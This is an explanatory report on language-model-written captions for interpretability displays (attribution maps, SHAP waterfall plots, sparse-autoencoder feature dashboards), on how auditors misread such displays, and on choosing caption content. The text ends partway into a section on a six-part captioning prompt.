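# Natural-language captions for interpretability displays: what they should say and whether they help auditors

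## The displays, their captions and the auditors who read them

An interpretability display is a picture, plot or panel meant to show how an AI model works or why it gave a particular output. Examples include a heatmap over the words of a sentence and a bar chart of the factors for and against a loan applicant. Engineers first made such displays to debug and validate their own models. Managers and auditors now use them too, as Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) observe in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, and many of these newer readers find them hard to interpret.

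A caption is the text that goes with a display and tells the reader how to read it or what it shows. Language models can now write fluent captions in seconds from the image of a plot, with or without notes on the model behind it. A fluent caption may not leave an auditor better informed, and studying whether it does first requires knowing what the displays contain.

### Three displays

**Attribution maps.** An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for its influence on one output. The parts may be words, pixels or table columns, and other names for the map are saliency map and heatmap. Suppose a model that sorts film reviews reads "The plot was dull but the acting shone" and outputs "positive". Its map might be:

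The (0.01) plot (−0.05) was (0.00) dull (−0.42) but (0.12) the (0.01) acting (0.15) shone (0.61)

On screen, colours usually represent the scores. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) call a word with a positive score salient towards the outcome and a word with a negative score salient against it. The sign depends on which outcome the map explains, so the word "dull" would normally have a positive score in a map of the outcome "negative". Feldhus and colleagues took their scores from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input moves from a blank reference to the real text.

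A **SHAP plot** shows how much each input feature, such as an applicant's income, moved a prediction up or down from a baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a game's payoff among the players according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. In SHAP, the input features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

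Take a bank's model that outputs a probability of approval. Its average output over all applicants is 0.60, and this is the baseline. One applicant has a low income and many years in the same job. If the model "knows" only the income, its expected output is 0.40; if it knows only the years in the job, 0.70; with both, it outputs 0.56. Add income first and income contributes −0.20, which leaves +0.16 for the job. Add the job first and the job contributes +0.10, which leaves −0.14 for income. The SHAP values are the averages over the two orders: −0.17 for income and +0.13 for years in the job. For any number of features the formula is

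$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all input features, *S* is any subset without feature *i*, and *f(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

The baseline and the contributions add up to the prediction (0.60 − 0.17 + 0.13 = 0.56), a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values combine it with two other conditions, that an absent feature gets zero and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact Shapley values take a long time to compute, so software approximates them, often by assuming that the input features are independent. Income and years in a job are related,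 so the software averages over some combinations of the two that almost no real applicants have.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, describe the most common layout, the waterfall plot. It starts at the baseline, red bars move the value right and blue bars move it left, and the final position is the prediction. The largest contribution is near the top. A force plot shows the same information in a single bar. SHAP also works on text, where, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains, each token (a word or piece of a word) gets its own value, and a heatmap can display these values. An attribution map and a SHAP plot may therefore show the same numbers in different forms.

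Both examples so far are local displays, which concern one prediction. Global displays summarise a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The SHAP beeswarm plot, for instance, has a row for each input feature and a dot in that row for every case. The dot's position shows the feature's contribution, and its colour shows the feature's value.

**Feature dashboards.** In this third kind of display, "feature" has a different meaning. A learned feature is a direction or unit inside the model that becomes active on some kind of input, and nobody has named it in advance. Many single neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them poor candidates for features, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many.

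*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes an SAE for a news classifier that represents each token, at the chosen layer, as 768 numbers. The SAE has 6,144 hidden units but can use only 8 at a time to reconstruct those numbers, and training reduces the reconstruction error. Other SAEs have no fixed limit on active units. Their training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the units' total activity, which also keeps most units inactive.

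A feature dashboard collects the evidence on one such unit. An invented one, for a chat model, could contain this:

| Part of the panel | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | apologies for late payment |
| Top activating texts | "**Sorry**, the rent will reach you on Friday" (9.4); "My **apologies** for missing the due date" (8.8); "So **sorry** this instalment is late" (8.7) |
| Activation density | active on 0.02% of tokens |
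| Output words it promotes most | "inconvenience", "delay" |

The description is this display's caption, and a language model usually writes it from a sample of activating texts. The three texts here fit the description, but they fit "apologies" just as well, and a reader cannot tell which is right without texts in which somebody apologises for something else.

Neuronpedia, a public platform for such panels, offers the same parts and a box where users can test their own text. In one of its dashboards, for a learned feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4o mini wrote the description "terms related to 'density' in various contexts". The panel is based on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each.

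### Who counts as an auditor

In this report, an auditor is anyone who examines a model to judge it, whatever their job title.

Banks have the most settled division of labour. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 letter, separates people who validate a model from people who review the validation. Validators decide whether the design is sound, where its limits lie and whether it needs correction. When a model's theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, they can use interpretability measures as one of their checks. Internal auditors judge whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous, and generally do not repeat the validators' work. Given the same SHAP plot, a validator would check whether the model relies on sensible factors, and an internal auditor would check whether the validator's conclusion follows from the plot. The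 guidance is not binding. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers the loan model above but not the chat model.

Regulators, who look at the bank from outside, must decide whether it understands its model well enough to answer for it and whether unlawful discrimination has gone undetected. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, expect explainability to be judged by degree. They also consider global explanations the main concern of developers, validators and regulators, and local ones the concern of customers. Much of the research, however, tests local displays on lay readers. An auditor who is given waterfall plots for single applicants has to infer the model's general behaviour from them.

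Other auditors work outside finance. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes "a reviewer, an instructor, a compliance officer" who needs to look inside a detector's decision and stress-test it, perhaps when the text is a student's essay. Outside evaluators check whether a developer's account of a model is accurate. Researchers who search for hidden behaviour, such as a goal that a model does not reveal in conversation, need only decide at each dashboard whether the learned feature deserves an experiment. Captions can also affect which displays these researchers see. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million learned features and other internal directions by description, and a feature with a wrong description may never come up.

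European law will add a related group, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system while it runs. Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, they must be able to interpret the system's output correctly with the tools available, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide when to disregard it. Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

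### From model to reader

The display and the caption stand between the model and the auditor's judgement. Feldhus and colleagues describe the first part of this chain with two equations. An explainer *e* takes the input words *W* and the model *m* and produces a map, *e(W, m) = S*. A verbaliser *v* takes the words and the map and produces text, *v(W, S) = S*<sub>V</sub>. The second equation does not include the model, so a caption writer who works this way cannot tell when the map is wrong.

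The chain can break in three places. One is display faithfulness, the agreement between the display and what the model actually computes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list known problems with explanation methods: they can misrepresent the model's decision, they can change drastically after a small change in the input, and no measure of their correctness is universally accepted. If the independence assumption distorts the loan applicant's −0.17, a caption that reports −0.17 repeats the distortion.

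A caption is accurate if it agrees with its display, and it can be inaccurate even when the display is sound. In one example from Feldhus and colleagues, GPT-3.5 captioned the map of a business news item and named "group" and "growth" as important words, though their scores were among the lowest. A caption can also give a score the wrong sign or mention a word that is not in the input.

Finally, even when the display and caption are both correct, the reader may misread them and conclude that a higher income would have raised the applicant's chances by 0.17. The SHAP value compares knowing this applicant's income with not knowing it, so a specific raise could move the output by more or less than 0.17. Such misreadings are common enough that a body of research covers them.

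A good caption fixes only this last problem. It can include a warning that a method is unstable, but it cannot make the display faithful, and its accuracy has to be ensured before anyone reads it. Clear prose may also make readers less likely to suspect a fault in a bad display.

The first two breaks are hard to separate on dashboards, because a feature description is both a caption for the panel and a claim about the model. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) documents eight learned features that did not respond to newly generated texts of the same kind as their activating examples, even though their descriptions scored above 0.9 on an automated test. The way the new texts began may explain three of these failures. The other five suggest that a description can fit the texts on the panel and still mislead about when the feature is active.

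### Captions and free-text rationales

A free-text rationale gives reasons for a prediction without deriving them from a display. For the film review, a caption might read: "'Shone' pushed most strongly towards 'positive'; 'dull' pushed against it." A rationale might read: "The review is positive because good acting makes up for a weak plot." The rationale is more satisfying, but an auditor can use the scores to check only the caption. Testing whether the rationale correctly describes how the model made its prediction would require experiments on the model.

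Studies often mix the two. Feldhus and colleagues classify their verbalised maps as a kind of free-text rationale, although the text is derived from the maps, and they found that GPT-3.5 added reasoning with no connection to the underlying model. Truss and colleagues distinguish more clearly between systems that explain a model directly and text that explains an existing visualisation, but their own captions also include information that is not in the image. One caption, for a heatmap of a circuit board, correctly warns that the map shows where the model found an anomaly, not why. It ends with a result from an earlier study, in which such heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result cannot be read from the heatmap, and it serves more to justify trust in the system than to explain the image. An experiment with such text measures the combined effect of the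 caption and the background information.

### What there is to understand

"Understanding" a display can mean three things. The reader may understand what the display shows, for example that income counted against this applicant more than years in the job counted in favour. The reader may understand what the model will do, for instance with a similar applicant who earns more. Or the reader may know whether to rely on the model. The waterfall plot shows the first directly and the second only in part. A reader can't tell from the plot alone whether to rely on the model, because that also depends on the model's error rate, its data and the consequences of a mistake, which the plot doesn't show.

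Kaufman and colleagues asked 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a loan model. They asked about the display, such as which input feature had the most predictive power. They also asked whether the model would approve the applicant, but a waterfall plot shows the answer in its top bar, so a correct answer is little evidence that a reader could predict new cases. They were right to measure trust separately, because the model favoured men, and in the comparison of six existing displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). A caption that lowers an auditor's trust in a model may therefore be working as it should.

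The same study compared comprehension, measured by questions with known answers, with perceived understanding, or how well people say they understand. The correlation was 0.33, too weak for one to substitute for the other. Yet Truss and colleagues measured understanding by agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works". *ContextualSHAP* (2025) also relied on ratings, noting that no standard metric exists for end users' comprehension.

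People who write captions for auditors, or judge those written by a language model, can work in the order in which errors arise. The first step is to find out what readers get wrong without a caption, because that determines what the caption should contain. The next step is to generate the text and check it against the display. Learned features need separate methods, since their descriptions must be scored against the features' own activations. Readers then take a comprehension test with questions that have known answers. These steps provide standards for judging experiments on how captions affect understanding, excess trust and success in real audits.

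## What readers get wrong without a caption

Most of the evidence on how people misread displays without captions comes from lay readers, so it is a better guide to what kinds of mistakes people make than to how often professional auditors would make them.

### Colour over words

An attribution map over text gives words with higher scores a darker shade. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the shading that way. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The scores behind the colours were random, so any effect of a word's length or meaning had to come from the reader. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effect of colour from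 that of other factors, allowing for people who rate everything high or low.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect the rise comes from the larger coloured area of a longer word. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings than their colour warranted. A word's rating also depended on how its shade ranked within the sentence, so people were comparing shades with each other rather than using a fixed scale.

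The team repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. A word's position in the sentence affected them only in the German study.

In a further test on 150 Wikipedia sentences, the same five researchers analysed responses from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*). They reproduced the effect of word length and found that adjacent words also had an effect. With random scores, a dark "New" made a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, because the two form a phrase. A dark neighbour that was not part of the same phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP values the pattern changed, and the influence within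 phrases came from the word on the right. These effects were much weaker than the effect of the word's own colour, and their direction varies too much for a caption to give a general warning.

A caption is a poor remedy for this kind of distortion, because a reader who knows about word length still sees a bigger patch of red on a longer word. Changing the display works better. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars, the influence of word length disappeared.

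### What image heatmaps leave out

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar images and the classifier's result on each. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12 images, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network to the pixels.

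People with heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7% of the classifier's results, against 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). This is a small gain on a task where random guessing would be right half the time. Participants expected the classifier to succeed in 67.3% of cases, but it succeeded in 42.9%. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its successes but only 36.7% of the animals it missed. The comparison between successes and misses is tentative because the researchers did not fully balance the order of the tasks.

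The heatmaps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed what the classifier was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features named by those with heatmaps were things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and people mentioned background and colour more often. A heatmap cannot highlight contrast or lighting, because neither belongs to particular pixels, yet both can affect the output. Heatmaps also don't help much when the classifier misses an animal. A heatmap for "horse" marks the evidence for that label, so it is almost blank if the classifier found little.

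Auditors usually need to know whether an output is right. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested directly whether people can tell. Its 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar images from the training data. By design, two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of these because the researchers had altered the image to fool the classifier.

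| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM computes its heatmap from the activity and gradients in a late layer of the network. Extremal Perturbation searches for the set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. On dog breeds, people shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps were significantly less accurate than people shown no heatmap, while GradCAM made no significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the heatmaps often marked a broad area of the dog's body rather than the detail that distinguishes the breed. On the altered dog photographs, people who saw any explanation tended to agree more with the wrong label.

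Heatmaps are sometimes useful. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results for unaltered photographs of everyday objects and animals to match how often easy and hard cases occur. After this adjustment, heatmap users' accuracy was as high as 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence score. Expertise may not make up for a weak display, however. Among 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time. The groups were tiny, and no expert worked without an explanation, so the comparison cannot show whether GradCAM helped them.

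### Numbers and the feeling of understanding

Precise numbers can impress readers who do not know what they mean. In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), people with and without a background in AI watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots behaved identically, but one gave reasons in words, one described its actions in words, and one displayed only numbers. The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each available action was, but participants did not know what they were or which action each one referred to.

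Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and the people with an AI background were more prone to it. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021), a shorter account of the study, reports that the AI group found this robot the hardest to understand and still judged it more intelligent. Some expected to be able to use the numbers later, although a Q-value doesn't explain why one action is better than another. People without the background took the numbers' obscurity as a sign of intelligence. The study measured impressions, not decisions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the robot into an error. Numbers can help when readers can interpret them. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, displays that explicitly gave each input feature's contribution improved comprehension and made bias in the loan models easier to detect.

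People also overrate what they have learned from a display. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. People feel sure they know how a complex thing works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002 for everyday devices and natural phenomena. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in 107 crowdworkers and 40 people supervised by a moderator. All were introduced to a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded by its SHAP value, and then explored it freely. Next they wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. Along the way, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

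The crowdworkers' average rating rose from 4.33 before they saw the shading to 4.75 afterward. They then answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their rating fell to 3.64. The supervised group answered an average of 2.85 correctly, and its rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73.

Bad marks would lower most people's opinion of their understanding, so the final drop in ratings is partly a response to the marks. An earlier stage provides better evidence for the illusion, because 48% of the supervised group lowered their rating after just trying to write an explanation. Only 25% of the crowdworkers did so, and they had spent much less time on the task. A caption that makes such a table easier to read could raise the first rating without changing the score on the eight questions.

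Chromik and colleagues cite work by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took such displays at face value and failed to use them to find faults in the data or model.

### A working list of misreadings

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study with experts on explanations under the EU's data protection law, several participants found SHAP plots confusing, and one said that written text was easier to understand than plots. A caption has to do more than satisfy that preference. The list below illustrates six misreadings with the loan applicant from the previous section, whose waterfall plot runs from 0.60 to 0.56, with income at −0.17 and years in the job at +0.13.

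| Misreading | Example | A sentence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong colour or sign | A red bar counts against the applicant | "Red bars raise the predicted chance of approval." |
| Wrong baseline | 0.56 is better than a neutral 0.50, so the applicant's details helped | "The bars start at 0.60, the model's average output." |
| Importance read as cause | A higher income would add 0.17 | "The income bar does not predict the effect of a raise." |
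| One case read as a general rule | The model always gives income more weight than years in the job | "These values apply to this applicant only." |
| Absence of highlight read as irrelevance | The model ignores any factor without a bar | "The plot omits effects smaller than 0.01." |
| Prior belief overriding the display | Years in the job cannot matter much | "Years in the job raised the output by 0.13." |

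Readers can misread the colours and the baseline because the display leaves out one fact about each. Red marks a rise in the output, but whether that is good for the applicant depends on what the model predicts. It is good if the model predicts approval, but in the table that Chromik and colleagues used, red marked a rise in the predicted risk of default. The baseline is the average output, 0.60, not one half, so our applicant's details lowered the output by 0.04, to 0.56. There is little evidence on how often readers make these two mistakes, but a one-sentence caption can correct both.

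**Importance read as cause.** A caption can warn readers that an important feature isn't necessarily a cause, but it cannot give them the right conclusion. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people wrongly believed that Shapley explanations told them enough to change an outcome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that explanation methods often highlight suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions despite having no statistical relation to the thing predicted. For instance, the time of a blood test may have nothing to do with illness but still help a model correct a reading that varies over the day.

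In interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), nine people studied three displays of a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. They generally read a display correctly when it contained the answer, but often invented an answer when it did not. Some looked at a curve of how the model's output changes with one feature and took its shape as evidence of that feature's importance. Giving people more displays through a dashboard or a chatbot did not reliably correct these mistakes. In a later test with 316 people, a chatbot that explained the display's limits and then supplied a suitable display did help, but the improvement cannot be credited to the explanation alone.

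**Readers can mistake one case for a general rule.** In the study by Chromik and colleagues, six participants thought aloud as they worked. One decided that credit history alone determined the prediction, and dropped the idea only after seeing an exception. Some built rules from two or three features, such as high risk for the self-employed in rural areas, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also had an effect. A caption can limit its claim to one applicant, but an auditor who wants the general rule needs more cases. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports that people understood SHAP explanations less well for cases near the boundary between two outcomes. People predicted the model's output better after seeing explanations of misclassified cases and of counterfactual cases, in which changed inputs lead to a different output.

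Whether a caption can explain a missing highlight depends on why the highlight is missing. One participant in the study by Schuff and colleagues gave a very pale symbol the lowest rating because it seemed to have no colour. In the loan table, an unshaded cell could mean that the model never used that column or that the effect was below one percentage point, and a caption can state which. For an image heatmap, a caption can warn that the method does not register lighting, but only further tests on the model would show whether lighting mattered.

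**Prior belief.** This is the hardest of the six errors to correct with a caption. The participant who gave the pale symbol the lowest rating also saw that a full stop was red, could not think why it would be important, and gave it a 3. A caption that repeats the score gives such a reader no new information. Pointing out that the result is surprising may work better, but these studies did not test that. The reader's doubt is also reasonable. If a model relies on a full stop, an auditor should think less of the model but still read the display as it stands.

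### Why a caption cannot rescue an unfaithful display

All of these corrections depend on the display reflecting the model. Nguyen and colleagues included one heatmap that did not reflect it. The heatmap came from PoolNet, a network trained to find the most eye-catching object in a picture, which had no access to the classifier whose labels people were judging.

One of the study's photographs shows a bee-eater that the classifier labelled "lorikeet". A PoolNet heatmap of it would probably cover the bird. The caption "The highlighted area is the bird" would then describe the heatmap accurately but would not explain why the classifier chose the wrong species, because the map would be the same whatever label the classifier gave. Adding detail about the head or the wings would make the caption more convincing but no more informative about the error.

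The PoolNet heatmap is made without the classifier, and readers are unlikely to notice this from their results. On everyday objects and animals, people were right 72.1% of the time with the PoolNet heatmap and 72.6% with GradCAM, which does use the classifier. The one useful sentence in a caption would state that the heatmap was made without the classifier, but a caption writer cannot learn that from the image. An auditor who reads that sentence should set the heatmap aside.

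Most unfaithful displays are harder to recognise because they do use the model but reflect it badly. One warning sign is instability. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that explanations can differ even when the data and the model stay the same. If two runs give the loan applicant's income scores of −0.17 and −0.05, a caption can report either number accurately, but somebody has to go back to the model to find out which is closer to what it computes.

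## Choosing what the caption should say

A caption has room for only a few sentences, so its writer has to choose which misreadings to prevent and which facts to report. Most of what a caption can contain falls into five kinds of statement:

| Kind of statement | Example for the loan applicant | What the writer needs |
|---|---|---|
| How to read the display | "Red bars raise the predicted chance of approval." | The rules the software uses to draw the plot |
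| What it shows here | "Income had the largest effect, −0.17." | The plotted values |
| Comparison | "The output is 0.04 below the model's average." | The baseline, or a second case |
| Outside knowledge | "People on low incomes miss more repayments." | A source other than the display |
| What it cannot show | "The income bar does not predict the effect of a raise." | Knowledge of the method |

Outside knowledge is the only one of the five that an auditor cannot check against the display, its data or the documentation of the method. The sentence about missed repayments may be true of borrowers but unrelated to why this model lowered its output.

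### What chart research offers

People who write captions for ordinary charts face the same choice. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, sorted 2,147 sentences about bar charts, line charts and scatter plots into four levels:

1. Construction: the chart type, title, axes and colours.
2. Statistics: averages, extremes and comparisons between points, such as which age group has the highest mortality.
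3. Patterns: trends and exceptions that a viewer sees in the picture, such as share prices that fluctuate but rise over a decade.
4. Context: knowledge from outside the chart, such as the financial crisis behind a fall in those prices.

Software can describe a chart's construction and statistics directly from its specification and data. In 2021 the two researchers considered context an almost uniquely human contribution, but language models now supply it readily, even unprompted.

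They then took 15 charts, wrote a description of each at every level, and asked 90 sighted and 30 blind readers to rank the descriptions by usefulness. Sighted readers ranked patterns and context highest, while blind readers preferred statistics and patterns. Of the blind readers, 63% insisted that a description should leave out the author's interpretation and background. One wanted "the time and space to interpret the numbers for myself" before reading any analysis. Among sighted readers, 41% said that the most useful descriptions told a story or drew a conclusion, and only 4% wanted context left out. An auditor has good reason to share the blind readers' preference, because auditors are supposed to reach an independent judgement.

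Both groups usually ranked descriptions of a chart's construction last, though about a fifth of the rankings put them first. This is weak evidence against explaining how to read a SHAP plot. The sighted readers rated their own grasp of data visualisation at 6.7 out of 7, and most people have seen a bar chart, whereas few lay readers know what red means in a waterfall plot. People also ranked what they thought would be useful, which may differ from what would have helped them.

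In *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions*, Kim, Setlur and Agrawala (2021) studied what people remember from charts and captions. They had 219 people mark the most prominent features of 43 line charts, such as a peak or a steep rise. For each chart, they wrote captions about the three most prominent features and about one minor feature, each with and without outside information. They also wrote a basic caption that described only the axes. Another 2,168 people each saw one chart with one caption or none, then listed their takeaways after the chart and caption had disappeared.

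When the caption described the most prominent feature, people's takeaways were mostly about that feature. People were more likely to mention a minor feature when the caption described it than when there was no caption, but they still mentioned the most prominent feature more often. The basic caption had no detectable effect on the takeaways.

Suppose an auditor is looking for discrimination, and the chart shows a bar of +0.02 for the loan applicant's postcode beside a bar of −0.17 for income. Even if the caption described the postcode, many readers would remember the income because its bar is larger. Kim and colleagues advise authors who caption a less prominent feature to change the chart too, by highlighting the feature, annotating it or zooming in.

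Readers were more likely to report the feature described in a caption when the caption included outside information. For 27 of the charts, the researchers had invented the data and used Wikipedia to find a plausible context. That context could not have explained the lines in those charts, but it still strengthened the caption's message. A false reason for a SHAP value may well have the same effect.

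The findings about emphasis probably apply to SHAP plots, where readers also have to divide their attention between large and small features. The findings about context apply less well. When a caption for a share-price chart mentions the financial crisis, it is still describing the market, as the line does. A sentence about low-income borrowers in a waterfall plot's caption describes people, while the bar describes a model, so a reader can easily mistake a fact about the people for the reason behind the model's output. The levels of caption content used in chart research also don't include statements about what a display cannot show. For interpretability displays, those statements have to be based on the misreadings described earlier.

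### Selecting words from an attribution map

A map of a film review can have 80 scores, and nobody wants to read a sentence about each. The simplest selection rule, top-*k*, names the *k* words with the highest scores. To measure how much of the map survives a selection, Feldhus and colleagues define coverage:

$$\text{Coverage}(S_V) = \frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\lVert S \rVert}$$

Each *v<sub>i</sub>* is the score of a word the caption mentions, and ‖*S*‖ is the total attribution in the map, here the sum of the absolute values of all scores.

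In the four-word text "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (−0.31) movie (0.15)", the absolute values of the scores add up to 1.35. A caption that names only "definitely" covers 0.75/1.35, or 56%, of that total. Adding "girl" raises the coverage to 1.06/1.35, or 79%. A top-2 rule that ranks words by signed score would add "movie" instead, because 0.15 is higher than −0.31, and would cover only 67%.

In their experiments, Feldhus and colleagues explained only the model's predicted label and counted only positive scores. Under that version of the formula, "definitely" alone covers 0.75/1.04, or 72%, and "girl" adds nothing. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it includes evidence against the outcome.

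Top-*k* also picks isolated words, which can be hard to interpret without their neighbours. Feldhus and colleagues designed two search methods that look for groups of words. Both move a window along the text and apply filters of ones and zeros to the scores inside it, keeping only the scores that line up with a one.

- **Convolution search** tries every arrangement that keeps at least two words and drops at least one. For a window of three words, the filters are (1 1 0), (1 0 1) and (0 1 1). In the film review from the first section, the window "the acting shone" has scores of 0.01, 0.15 and 0.61, and the last filter picks out "acting shone". The middle filter skips a word, so this search can also pair words that are not adjacent.
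- **Span search** keeps an unbroken block in the middle of the window, as in (0 1 1 1 0). It always produces a continuous phrase.

A group of words becomes a candidate if its average score per word exceeds the average score of the top *n* per cent of words in the text. An alternative test also requires the group's average to exceed a value based on the standard deviation of the scores. The program takes up to five candidates from each search, adds the five highest-scoring single words, joins any that are adjacent, and recalculates their coverage. It keeps the top quarter by coverage, or the best candidate if none qualifies, and inserts the result into a template such as "The words … are most important."

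Feldhus and colleagues argue that phrases are easier to interpret than separate words, and they accept lower coverage to use them. A bigger problem for an auditor is that the searches average signed scores. "Dull" has a score of −0.42 in the film review, the second strongest in the text, but no group built around it could pass a positive threshold. The caption would mention "acting shone", which covers 55% of the absolute attribution. Naming "shone" and "dull" would cover 75% and would also show that one of the words counted against the model's prediction.

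Coverage can also show that naming a few words is the wrong format for a caption. If 80 words share the attribution equally, naming five of them covers only about 6% of it. An accurate caption for such a map would state that no small group of words accounts for the output. Feldhus and colleagues avoided this problem in their human study by excluding texts of more than 80 tokens and maps with very evenly spread scores.

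The program's selection is at least predictable. When GPT-3.5 chose the words itself, it mentioned the highest-scoring ones less often and tended to skip unintuitive ones, such as function words. An auditor may care most about those words, so it is safer to let the program select them and have the language model only phrase the caption.

### Selecting features from a SHAP plot

For tabular data, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, select the four input features with the largest absolute SHAP values and give a language model a table of them. Each row has the feature's name, a short description, its SHAP value, its value in this case and its average in the training data. They prompt the model for a story of about ten sentences that conveys each feature's rank and sign and briefly suggests why the feature might have had that effect.

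Sorting features by absolute value keeps strong evidence both for and against a prediction. In one example, a model predicts whether a football team will have the Man of the Match. The team's two goals raised the probability by 0.134, and its eight attempts on goal lowered it by 0.051. Asking for rank and sign is also worthwhile. Four language models each ranked 13 to 19 percentage points more of the features correctly with a detailed prompt than with a brief prompt containing the same data.

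The team's eight attempts were below the table's average of 12.3, which is an average of inputs. It is easy to confuse with the SHAP baseline, which is an average of the model's outputs. "Below average" could refer to either, so a caption for the loan applicant should specify "below the average income" or "below the model's average output".

The suggested reason is the weakest part of the rule. In the football example, the narrative includes the statement that scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance, which sounds right but is not in the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions, and tested them by reversing the ranks and signs in the table before giving it to the language models. Sometimes the models' output restored the sensible sign without mentioning the change. Otherwise it included justifications for claims such as "scoring goals hurts a team's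 chances". The researchers expected these justifications to have higher perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model, but it was not consistently higher. A plausible reason is therefore poor evidence that the SHAP value makes sense.

Other studies use similar rules with different cut-offs. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens, Hinns and colleagues told GPT-4 to explain only the most important features, in at most eight sentences with a summary at the end. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI models at once, used the top three SHAP features. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a table much like the one in the football example.

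Any fixed number of features will sometimes be wrong, because three features may account for nearly all of one prediction and very little of the next. SHAP contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, so a caption can easily report the total it leaves out. Suppose a loan model with 30 input features has a baseline of 0.60 and an output of 0.48. If the four features in the caption add up to −0.10, the other 26 must add up to −0.02. That total could include contributions of +0.05 and −0.07, so the caption should also give the size of the largest effect it leaves out.

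### A six-part prompt

Truss and colleagues specified the content of a caption in more detail than most. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol background on the model and an image of each display, and asked for a caption with six parts: the use case, the type of visualisation, how to read it, what it shows in this instance, an example or analogy, and the implication. Their caption for the circuit-board heatmap shows what each part contributes.

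Readers do need to know the use case, even though it is outside knowledge. The model gives each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a board that scores below 90 is rejected. Without this information, a reader might not know whether a high score is good or bad.

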